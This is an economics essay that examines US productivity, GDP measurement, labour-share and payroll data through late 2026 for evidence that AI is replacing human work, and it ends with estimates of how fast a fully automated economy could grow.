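Suppose firms buy machine workers as equipment and software. Capital input grows by 20% a year, human hours fall by 5%, capital has a weight of 0.4 and technology does not change. Output then grows by 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5%, and output per hour by about 10%. TFP growth is zero, because the extra capital accounts for all of the extra output.

TFP could stay flat even during explosive growth. In the Y = c·A·K economy with constant technology, capital's weight approaches one and output grows exactly as fast as capital, which leaves no growth to attribute to TFP. Weak TFP growth is therefore poor evidence against copyable labour. Weak growth in output per hour is much better evidence against its use on a large scale. TFP does rise when AI is worth more to its users than they pay for it, or when firms find better ways of working with it.

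A survey of executives, summarised by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, found that most firms using AI rent it from providers and have added little capital of their own. Industry-level accounts, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), count rented AI as a purchased service. A law firm that replaced half its clerks with a subscription would therefore show a large rise in output per hour but little change in capital or TFP. The capital would be counted in the industry that owns the data centre.

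### The figures for late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that nonfarm business output per hour grew 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020. The first estimate was 3.6%. Most of the revision came from output growth, which the bureau raised by 1.2 percentage points. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.

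These quarterly figures are all annualised, so they show what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. In the quarter itself, output per hour rose by about 1.2%. Annualising also magnifies errors, so a 1.2-point revision means the bureau had missed only about 0.3% of the quarter's output.

Output per hour rose by 2.4% over the whole year to the third quarter. That figure was also revised, from the 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, but by much less. It is so far below 4.9% because of the quarters in between.

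| Quarter | First estimate, annualised | Later estimate, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | – | 1.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Q2 2026 | – | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The January 2026 edition of *Productivity and Costs* reported headline productivity growth of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, but growth of only 1.9% over the year. The next two quarters did not show a take-off. The bureau's figure for the fourth quarter was 1.8% (FloorDaily, *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026), and Quartz (2026) reports 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026.

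The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises older figures. In March 2026 it lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters but left its output estimates unchanged, which raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

With the latest data, that rate is 2.3%, well above the 1.5% of 2007–19 but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Growth is also uneven. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations, the figure in the release that looks most like a boom, but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing.

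The computer and internet boom is a better comparison. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) gives average yearly growth in the business sector, with TFP adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

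More capital and more intensive use of it contributed 1.3 points a year in the latest period, nearly double their earlier contribution. This resembles the pattern in the machine-worker example, though on a small scale, and also the 1990s, when labour productivity pulled ahead of TFP from about mid-1996.

The San Francisco Fed ran both measures through a statistical model that estimates the chance that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. At the end of 2025 that chance was about 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. When its economists gave the model data only up to 1997, the internet boom looked uncertain too. The model can therefore be slow to detect a real acceleration, so a low reading now is only weak evidence that one hasn't begun.

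### Did AI cause the rise?

The best-known case that AI is raising productivity came from Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the customer-support study. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes his reaction in February 2026 to a revision that cut 2025 US job gains from 584,000 to 181,000. Because output had kept growing, he estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", but cautioned that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm it.

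The official figures came in lower. Output per hour was on average 2.1% higher in 2025 than in 2024, and in the last quarter it was 2.5% higher than a year earlier. When he wrote, GDP was on course to grow 3.7% in the fourth quarter, but the bureau later put growth in nonfarm business output at 1.5%. The jobs revision was real, but he inferred a larger surge from it than the official figures show.

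Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them instead to a decade of conventional automation, capital spending, and firms hiring less after overexpanding in the pandemic, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, although they expect large and persistent effects later. An economist quoted in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) adds that people have stayed longer in their jobs and become better at them.

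The timing supports Daco's view. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the economist Chad Syverson dates the faster trend to the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT was released and while AI investment was still small. But AI could have helped sustain the faster growth after it began, and Syverson thinks it may be contributing by now, so the start date alone cannot settle what drove growth in 2026.

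Comparing industries is a more direct test, since AI should raise productivity first in the industries that use it most. Syverson compared each sector's AI use with the change in its contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. The two were positively related, but too weakly to rule out chance. Much of the weakness is due to retail, which uses little AI but improved a great deal. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but choosing which sector to exclude after seeing the results can make a relationship look stronger than it is.

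Li finds that professional services now contribute more than before the pandemic, but three other heavy users (information, finance and education) do not. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts sectors into high, medium and low exposure to AI and finds that the productivity trends of the three groups have stayed fairly consistent. Highfill and Samuels (2026) work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, they find that AI raises productivity in their baseline model, but the result depends on how they specify the model.

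Productivity growth is strongest in the information sector, where output per worker grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector's growth had already averaged 7.68% since 2010, and it employs only 1.8% of workers. The sector also includes data centres, so some of the rise comes from selling AI rather than using it.

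The economist Nick Bloom gives two reasons why large gains in trials have not produced a clearer rise in total productivity in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), his slides for a February talk. He says the gains are consistently high for certain tasks or up to a certain complexity, beyond which AI becomes highly unreliable. He also says researchers tend to study jobs where large gains seem likely. Like Jones and Tonetti, he expects an explosion and a weak-link slowdown to look alike for many years.

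On this evidence, Daco is probably right about how the rise began, but Brynjolfsson may still be right about how it will continue. Nobody has shown that AI accounts for most of the rise.

### What the figures miss

US GDP leaves out most of the value that Nvidia creates by designing AI chips. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives the example of a chip that Nvidia pays $10,000 to have made abroad. Nvidia sells it there for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells it to a US data centre for $50,000. GDP counts the $50,000 as investment, then subtracts it as an import. The $30,000 that Nvidia added should count as an export, but customs didn't record one because the chip didn't cross the US border when Nvidia sold it. The BEA confirmed that it lacks the data to count such sales.

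Epoch AI estimates that this omission lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 points over the past year, and that the gap could approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028. The first figure uses Nvidia's US operating income as a stand-in for the missing value, which seems reasonable. The second depends on that income continuing to grow exponentially, so it is better read as a warning. The missing output belongs to a company that supplies AI, so adding it to GDP would not show whether customers are replacing workers.

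Gross domestic income (GDI) is a partial check for unrecorded output of this kind. It adds up the wages, profits and taxes from production, including Nvidia's profits. If paid AI work were missing from GDP on a vast scale, GDI should be well above GDP. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9% below, although GDI has its own errors, such as people underreporting their income to the tax authorities.

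**Rented computing.** The BEA counts spending as investment if it buys assets that firms use repeatedly, as The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* explains. A firm that spends $1 million on servers records an investment. If it rents the same computing power to develop a product, it records a running cost, which cancels out the provider's sale in GDP, so GDP rises only when the product sells. Korinek and McKelvey, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), estimate that the whole US AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of GDP. Even if all of it were missing, the level of GDP would be less than 1% too low.

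Statisticians often estimate a service's output from its revenue, and Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort this estimate. If a lawyer uses AI to draft a contract for $500 instead of $1,000 and the price index misses the change, output appears to halve. A free chatbot that drafts the same contract adds no revenue.

The largest error in the productivity statistics could be that they miss improvements in the quality of AI output. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI sector's quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. With a weight of 0.8% and an elasticity of one, that would add about 2.7 percentage points to a year's growth. It would add only about 1 point if spending on AI had doubled and its quality-adjusted price had fallen by 40%, the rate Zhu found for tokens. Both numbers overstate what is missing, because much of the benefit goes to businesses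 and appears in GDP when they sell more.

**Reorganisation.** Firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work before they benefit from AI. Suppose a company moves 5 of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its processes. Measured output falls by about 5% while hours stay the same, even though those five people are building something valuable. Once the new processes work, output rises, but the investment behind the rise was never recorded, so TFP looks better than it is. Economists call this dip and later overshoot the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson, Syverson and colleagues found that for earlier technologies the dip could last well over a decade and hide a total of 10% or more of productivity, where 10% over ten years is about a percentage point a year.

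Because of the J-curve, slow growth is only weak evidence that AI isn't raising productivity. But the J-curve is too flexible to be evidence that AI is raising it, since believers can attribute slow growth to the dip phase and fast growth to the harvest phase. If the harvest phase has begun, as Brynjolfsson argued, measured growth should soon start to exaggerate AI's effect.

The economist Michael Spence has gone further, suggesting that the transformation may barely show up in statistics (Khanna 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*). That may be true of an early stage. But even if all these errors were near the top of their ranges and none overlapped, growth in output per hour would be between 6% and 7% instead of 2.4%. That would be an extraordinary boom but still far short of explosive growth.

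### How building data centres raises GDP

GDP counts a data centre as investment while it is still under construction. Suppose one costs $1 billion, with $700 million spent on imported servers and the rest on US construction and equipment. Investment rises by $1 billion, the $700 million of imports is subtracted, and US GDP is $300 million higher before the servers have done any work.

Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, but imports of chips and similar goods held economic growth back, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that the boom also raised demand much more than GDP in 2025. Some data-centre construction also displaces other building. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*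 (Baker, 2026) notes that investment in other structures has fallen since the start of 2025.

Building data centres has a limited effect on measured productivity because it adds hours worked as well as output. The larger effect may come when the centres open. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that sales of computing from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. If a centre with 100 employees adds $500 million of value a year, that is $5 million per employee. Opening many such centres would raise average output per hour even if no tasks elsewhere were automated.

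### What reading would count

Output per hour grew by about 3% a year in the boom of 1995–2004, or 3.3% by Li's measure. Syverson adds that earlier general-purpose technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. A few years at 3% would therefore put AI in the same class as electricity or the computer. Growth would have to average perhaps 4% or more for four or five years to suggest something new, which leaves some room for revisions to the data. A jump of 5 to 10 points would suggest this sooner, since Syverson knows of no such rise across a whole economy.

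Productivity gains in recession years should not count as evidence that the singularity has begun. When firms lay off their less skilled workers, average output per hour rises even without new technology, as it did in 2020.

The gains should also reach industries that use AI, such as finance, law, education and health care, not only those that make chips, software and computing services. An early sign would be a gap between heavy and light users that widened beyond its pre-AI size. If capital intensity then accounted for most of the growth while human hours fell, the pattern would match copyable labour more closely than the 1990s did, when TFP accounted for 2 of the 3.3 points of growth.

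Year-on-year growth of 2.4% is well short of this. Growth was 4.9% in the third quarter, so the next three quarters would have to average about 2.8% just to match the 1996–2004 pace for one year. The bureau will publish the first of those three figures on 4 February 2027.

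## Reading wages, employment and labour's share of income

When output per hour rises, the extra income goes to workers, to owners of capital, or to both. The split is evidence about whether machines are replacing people, because cheaper machines reduce labour's share of income only if firms can readily use them in place of workers.

### What cheaper AI does to income shares

Let K be the amount of AI capital that firms use and r its rental price, the cost of using one constant-quality unit for a year. Let L be hours of human work and w the hourly wage. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour,

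K/L = constant × (w/r)^σ

AI capital earns r·K and workers earn w·L. Multiplying both sides by r/w turns the left side into the ratio of those two incomes and lowers the exponent on the right by one. In logarithms,

ln(capital share / labour share) = constant + (σ−1)·ln(w/r)

Suppose the rental price of AI capital halves relative to wages. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour, is 1.25, firms use 2.38 times as much AI capital per hour of work and spend 19% more on it relative to wages. If σ is 0.7, they use 1.62 times as much and spend 19% less. The same fall in price can therefore lower labour's share in the first case and raise it in the second, so the price alone is weak evidence of whether AI is replacing workers.

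The constant depends on which tasks AI can do, so it rises when AI becomes able to do new ones. AI's share of income can then grow for a time even if σ is below one.

The early effects would be small in any case. Suppose AI capital earns 1% of national income, workers earn 60% and other capital's share stays at 39%. If the price of AI fell 13-fold relative to wages and σ were 1.25, AI's share would rise to about 1.9% and labour's would fall by less than one percentage point.

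### The rental price of AI

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, preliminary draft, April 2026) proposes two indicators of the spread of AI: the share of income that AI capital earns and the rate at which its rental price falls. A falling rental price shows that AI producers are becoming more efficient relative to the rest of the economy. The income share is indirect evidence of how readily other firms replace labour with AI.

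The rental price depends on what economists call the user cost of capital:

r = P × (ρ + δ + π)

P is the price of a new unit of AI capital, ρ is the real return that investors require, δ is the rate at which the unit wears out, and π is the rate at which P falls relative to other prices. The draft prints a minus sign before π, but the derivation in its footnote gives a plus sign when π is a rate of fall, because the rent has to cover the owner's loss in value.

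For example, a $30,000 chip with a required return of 5% and wear of 15% a year has to earn $6,000 a year in rent if chip prices are stable. If the price of equivalent chips starts falling by 40% a year, it has to earn $18,000, because the 40% loss in value is added to the required return and wear. After that, the rent falls by 40% a year along with the price of new chips, but takes a little over two years to drop below $6,000. A sudden acceleration in AI progress can therefore make AI capital more expensive to use at first.

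Bontadini and colleagues also built a trial price index from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. They averaged each model's list prices for input and output tokens and divided the result by the model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. After excluding two releases with unusual prices, they found that the adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year (uncertainty range 14% to 56%), compared with 24.5% for token prices alone.

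This is close to Zhu's result for tokens, but far slower than the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye found for a fixed score. The trial index is also flawed because it divides by the score, as if a model with twice the score supplied twice as much AI. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of zero does not mean zero capability. Adding 100 points to every score would leave the ranking of models unchanged but make the measured price fall more slowly.

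### How rented AI distorts the shares

National accounts usually count rented AI as a purchased service, which also distorts income shares. Suppose an accountancy firm has sales of $10 million, pays $6 million in wages and $1 million for rented AI, and keeps $3 million. Statisticians subtract the $1 million from its sales, which leaves value added of $9 million and a labour share of 67%. If the firm owned the AI instead of renting it, its value added would be $10 million and its labour share 60%.

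The missing $1 million appears in the AI provider's income instead, so the national labour share is roughly right, but AI seems to matter less in the industries that use it and more in the one that sells it. Bontadini and colleagues point out that this also biases estimates of σ downwards in the industries that use AI. If providers earn unusually high profits, the national capital share can overstate how much capital contributes to production. International accounting rules revised in 2025 count some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as the user's own investment, but not ordinary pay-per-use AI.

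In the US data, software capital's share of income has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the industries that produce software. In other industries, digital capital's share has risen only modestly. Adding cloud payments back to the industries that make them raises that share noticeably, but those payments include a lot of ordinary computing. So far, the data show a boom in software production more clearly than a replacement of workers across the economy.

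### Estimates from before generative AI

Bontadini and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between labour and capital, with all capital treated as one group. They used data on nine industries in 12 countries for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019.

They then separated capital into digital equipment (computers, software and communications equipment), other physical capital, and other intangible assets such as research and organisational know-how. With more than two inputs, they used Morishima elasticities, which measure how the ratio of two inputs responds when the price of one changes and the firm readjusts all its inputs. All the elasticities were below one. The elasticity between labour and digital equipment was 0.59 for a change in the equipment's price, so halving that price would cut the equipment's share of costs relative to labour's by about a quarter.

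In a simulation where digital equipment became 10% cheaper every year, its share of costs fell to zero within 30 years and labour's share rose. Labour's share rose further when equipment became 20% cheaper every year and other intangibles 10% cheaper. The share of exactly zero comes from extending a simple equation too far, but the direction of these changes follows from elasticities below one and is what weak links would produce.

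The simulated prices are also well outside the range of the data, in which digital equipment became only 0.6% cheaper a year in 2011–2019. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that AI could push the elasticities above one if it automated tasks that used to require human judgement.

### Would full automation change the elasticity?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that it would. In the past, they write, capital and labour were gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and evidence that, among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. If capital had already been able to do without labour, each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in leading economies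 has been roughly steady.

Full automation would remove the need for people to operate the machines. Capital and labour would then become gross substitutes, and the capital share would rise towards 100% as machines accumulated.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that most current estimates of the elasticity are well below one. He finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier, but objects to the assumption that a rising capital share must reach 100%, since it could rise from 30% to 70% and stop there.

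The difference depends on whether investors always find it worthwhile to add more capital. With an elasticity above one, each extra dollar of machines adds less output than the last, but the gain never falls below some minimum. Suppose that minimum is 25 cents a year and investors require 5 cents after covering wear and loss of value. If those losses are 15 cents, accumulation can continue without limit. If they are 25 cents, it stops at a finite level, and the economy gets richer without growing faster forever. Albrecht expects rapid AI progress to increase these losses because each new model makes older equipment less valuable.

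The progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes new ones cheaper, which weakens that objection. In the chip example, the rent rose at first but fell below its starting point within about two years.

Estimates below one for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour suggest that the two had not become gross substitutes by 2019. This fits Trammell and Patel's account of the past. It does not refute their argument about full automation, because the machines in those studies still needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel do not predict when full automation will arrive, so their argument cannot establish that capital and labour are becoming gross substitutes now.

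### Why the two US labour shares differ

Both main measures of labour's share are at record lows. The first is labour's share of nonfarm business output, covered in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Bureau put it at 52.7% for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The second is employees' wages and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (GDI), which was 49.6% in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That share is on course to be below half for 2026 as a whole, for the first time in any year since records began in 1929.

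The nonfarm business figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labour, while the GDI figure counts only employees' pay. GDI also covers the whole economy, including government, farms and housing. Including government raises labour's share because much of its output consists of pay. Including housing lowers it because nearly all the income from a home goes to its owner, including the rent that statisticians assume owner-occupiers pay themselves. If businesses produce $100 and pay workers $55, adding $10 of housing with no wages reduces labour's share from 55% to 50%.

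Labour's share of income can fall even while pay rises. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay in nonfarm businesses rose by 0.7% after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.4%. If the prices firms charged rose in line with consumer prices, that gap would have lowered labour's share by about 0.9 percentage points.

### Other reasons for the decline

Labour's share of income began a sustained decline in about 2001, long before generative AI, though AI may be adding to it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that labour's share in the nonfarm business sector was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

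**Profits and market power.** Firms can reduce labour's share by raising their markups, without changing how they produce. If wages are 60% of a firm's costs and it sells at 10% above cost, workers receive 54.5% of its revenue. If it raises its markup to 15%, they receive 52.2%. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations has been unusually high since the pandemic. That shift came too early for AI to be a likely cause. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, these companies' profits per unit of output rose 18.7%, while their labour costs per unit fell 0.8%.

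The AI boom can also raise the profits of companies that sell AI without replacing any of their customers' workers.

**Housing and depreciation.** Rising rents can lower labour's share of GDI, but they explain less of the fall in the nonfarm business series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes. Equipment that wears out sooner affects both measures. Suppose workers receive $54 of every $100 of output and firms need $15 to replace worn-out capital. If the replacement cost rises to $18 and workers receive $52, their share of gross output falls by two points, but their share of what remains after replacement stays just over 63%. Trammell cites work by the economist Matthew Rognlie showing that correcting for housing, depreciation and the prices of capital goods reverses a well-known pattern in British and French data.

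In its first estimate for the second quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7%, but fell at a rate of 3.1% after inflation. When firms' prices rise this much faster than wages, labour's share falls until wages catch up.

These explanations can operate together, but other data can help to separate them.

| Cause of a lower labour share | What else should change |
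|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Employment or pay falls first in work that AI can do |
| Firms widen their margins | Prices rise relative to costs, with no clear link to AI use |
| Equipment wears out sooner | Labour's share after depreciation stays steadier |
| Prices rise faster than wages | Labour's share recovers as wages catch up |

### Employment by age and exposure to AI

The best-known evidence on the first of these comes from payroll data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes the Canaries Dashboard, which the lab runs with the research arm of the payroll company ADP. At launch, the dashboard followed 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, these firms employed 4.6 million workers whose occupations were known. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by how much of their work language models could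 help with, then compares employment across five groups.

Between November 2022 and April 2026, employment for all ages combined grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed occupations (1.1% a year) than in the least exposed (2.0%). Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use similar data up to June 2026. They find that employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The young workers' gap comes mainly from reduced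 hiring, and little of it from layoffs or resignations.

Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI, but was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. This difference makes a general slowdown in hiring a less complete explanation for the decline.

The latest figures show continued weakness in exposed occupations, but no collapse. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated on 21 October, shows that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% higher in the least exposed. Over the latest year, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. In the least exposed, it fell by 3.6% for young women but rose by 1.1% for young men. For both sexes, the gap was smaller than its yearly average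 since November 2022, so the most and least exposed occupations may be diverging more slowly.

### What the payroll data can show

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap narrows when they account for occupations' education requirements, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Their sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that improving their data made the estimates that adjust for firms' overall hiring more sensitive to technical choices.

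They also give reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or allow for remote work. Exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a correction of pandemic hiring.

The Stanford lab's review of other research describes conflicting results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in US firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar age patterns in Denmark, but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. Yale's Budget Lab found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment.

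The Danish result is the hardest to explain if AI is the cause, because firms that encourage AI use should be the first to need fewer beginners. But workers may use AI without encouragement, and firms may hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve. The payroll data are good evidence that something has changed for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and moderate evidence that AI is part of the reason.

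Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would explain little of the fall in labour's share of income. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022. If about two-thirds of them were in the two most exposed groups, the same proportion as among workers of all ages, the gap amounts to about 1% of total employment. It would be a smaller share of total pay, because young workers usually earn less.

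Base pay has hardly responded so far, although the data leave out bonuses and company shares. If copyable labour were replacing people on a large scale, pay for exposed work should eventually fall too. Employers may start by hiring fewer beginners because cutting existing workers' pay is difficult, so new hires' pay is the better series to watch.

### What reading would count

A stronger sign would be a fall in labour's share well beyond the old trend. In the nonfarm business series, the share has fallen by about 0.2 percentage points a year on average since 1960. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it falls by about three points a year. A fall of at least one point a year for three or four years would be hard to attribute to the old trend, provided that wider profit margins and faster depreciation did not account for it.

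Industries that use AI heavily should lead the fall in labour's share, once statisticians count rented AI as part of the capital those industries use. A fall that came mostly from chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers would show who profits from selling AI, but not that their customers need fewer people. Stanford's tracker already lists the capital share among its indicators of strong evidence of transformation, but does not break it down by industry.

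Pay for exposed work should fall at the same time, first relative to pay for other work and eventually in real terms. Where a machine can do everything a worker does, wages would fall with the machine's cost per accepted task, and w/r would stop rising even as AI became cheaper. This corresponds to a very high σ in the share equation. Income would shift to capital mainly because firms kept adding machines.

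As of late 2026, only the low labour share is clearly present, and it has several possible causes besides copyable labour. The monthly ADP records include pay as well as employment, so a fall in starting pay for exposed occupations could show up there long before it noticeably changed the national labour share.

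## Testing whether capital can reproduce itself without workers

Labour's share of income can fall for many reasons, so a more direct test is to look at how much human work goes into making new machines. Labour stops limiting growth only if an economy can produce robots, chips and power plants with almost no human work anywhere in the supply chain. Trammell and Korinek describe this as machines that can self-replicate, and it is what turns an ordinary economy into the Y = c·A·K one.

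Automating one stage of production is not enough for capital to reproduce itself without workers. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) reports that the Japanese company FANUC has had robots assembling robots day and night in a plant near Mount Fuji since 2001. But those robots contain steel, motors and chips from suppliers that employ people, and economic growth still depends on labour 25 years later.

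### Following a dollar down the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the fraction of spending on a good that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose a chip sells for $100. The maker's owners keep $40, its workers receive $20 and its suppliers receive $40. If half of the suppliers' $40 ends up with owners of capital, those owners and the maker's owners receive $60 in total, so the adjusted share is 60%.

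If the chip maker replaced all its workers and its owners kept the $20, the share would rise only to 80%, because the suppliers would still pay wages. In general, a good's adjusted share is

s = k + a₁·s₁ + a₂·s₂ + …

where k is the part of each dollar that the final producer's owners keep, a₁ is the part it spends with its first supplier, and s₁ is that supplier's own adjusted share. Electronics makers buy electricity and power companies buy electronics, so economists have to solve the equations for all industries together.

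This method also deals with rented AI, because it follows a customer's payments through to the data centre's owners.

At 100%, nobody in a good's supply chain earns a wage. A good can reach 100% only if all its suppliers do too, so the good and all its inputs would come from a closed group of automated industries. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) therefore treats 100% as a full self-replication loop.

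Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, normally count only the materials and services a firm uses up as its inputs. The income that pays for its buildings and machines counts as capital income, even if people built them. A hydroelectric dam with no staff and no suppliers would therefore score 100%, even if thousands of people had built it. This makes the share most informative for the goods that make up machines and factories, such as electronics, machinery and construction.

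The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the share for electronics manufacturing and for the sector where it is highest. In its update of 1 July 2026, the electronics share was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share was flat and below its peak from earlier this century. The ordinary national capital share kept rising over the same period, so owners of capital are getting more of the country's income, but there is no sign that electronics needs fewer people.

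Official data suggest that capital is a long way from reproducing itself without workers. *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure* (Samuels and Senel, 2026) traces US spending back through domestic suppliers from 1997 to 2023. On average, about 53% of investment spending went to workers in the US, 29% to capital and the rest to imports. For consumer spending, workers received 48% and capital 41%. The goods needed to reproduce capital therefore depend more on human work than consumer goods do.

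The share of investment spending that went to workers without a college degree fell steadily, from a high of 35% to a low of 24%. But the share that went to graduates rose and overtook it after the 2008 recession, which suggests that much of the shift was from non-graduates to graduates.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Input-output tables can also show how quickly capital could multiply if nobody had to work. Take an economy with a single product that serves as both material and machine. Each dollar of yearly output uses up m dollars of materials and needs b dollars of capital, which wears out at the rate δ. If the economy reinvests everything left over, it grows at

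g = (1 − m)/b − δ

With m = 0.5, b = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, g is 0.61 a year. If workers also took 35 cents of every dollar and spent it on consumption, g would be only 0.11.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for 398 US industries. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts from the equation

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the materials each one uses, D the worn-out capital it replaces and B the capital it needs. The task is to find the mix of industries that gives the largest g, known as the Von Neumann growth rate.

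Binder took data on materials from official input-output tables, capital stocks and their rates of wear from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and plants' operating hours from Census surveys. With free labour and today's operating hours, g is also 0.61. This is a continuous rate, so output grows by 84% a year and doubles in about 14 months. If every plant ran around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, g would be 0.85.

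Binder then adds the costs and delays that the assumption of free labour leaves out. A humanoid robot costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, so it replaces about four full-time workers. An eight-chip server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and does the cognitive work of about 130 people. That is roughly $3,300 per worker, well below Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000. Replacing workers with these machines, instead of assuming free labour, lowers growth only from 0.85 to 0.79, because most of the capital is in factories, buildings and equipment that the economy needs anyway.

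Rapid growth would also force mining and oil companies to exploit worse deposits. Binder allows for this by assuming that extraction needs twice as much capital, which reduces g to 0.70.

Construction delays matter more when an economy grows quickly. At a growth rate of 0.79 per year, capital that sits idle for two years could otherwise have multiplied almost fivefold. Binder raises each good's capital requirement by the growth lost while it sits idle. Because that lost growth depends on the economy's growth rate, he repeats the calculation until the two are consistent. He assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since materials arrive gradually during construction, a six-month average corresponds to a building time of about a year. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

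People would also consume part of the output. Binder uses a standard model of saving to estimate how much, and this consumption roughly halves the growth rate. The table shows how many months output would take to double after he adds each step.

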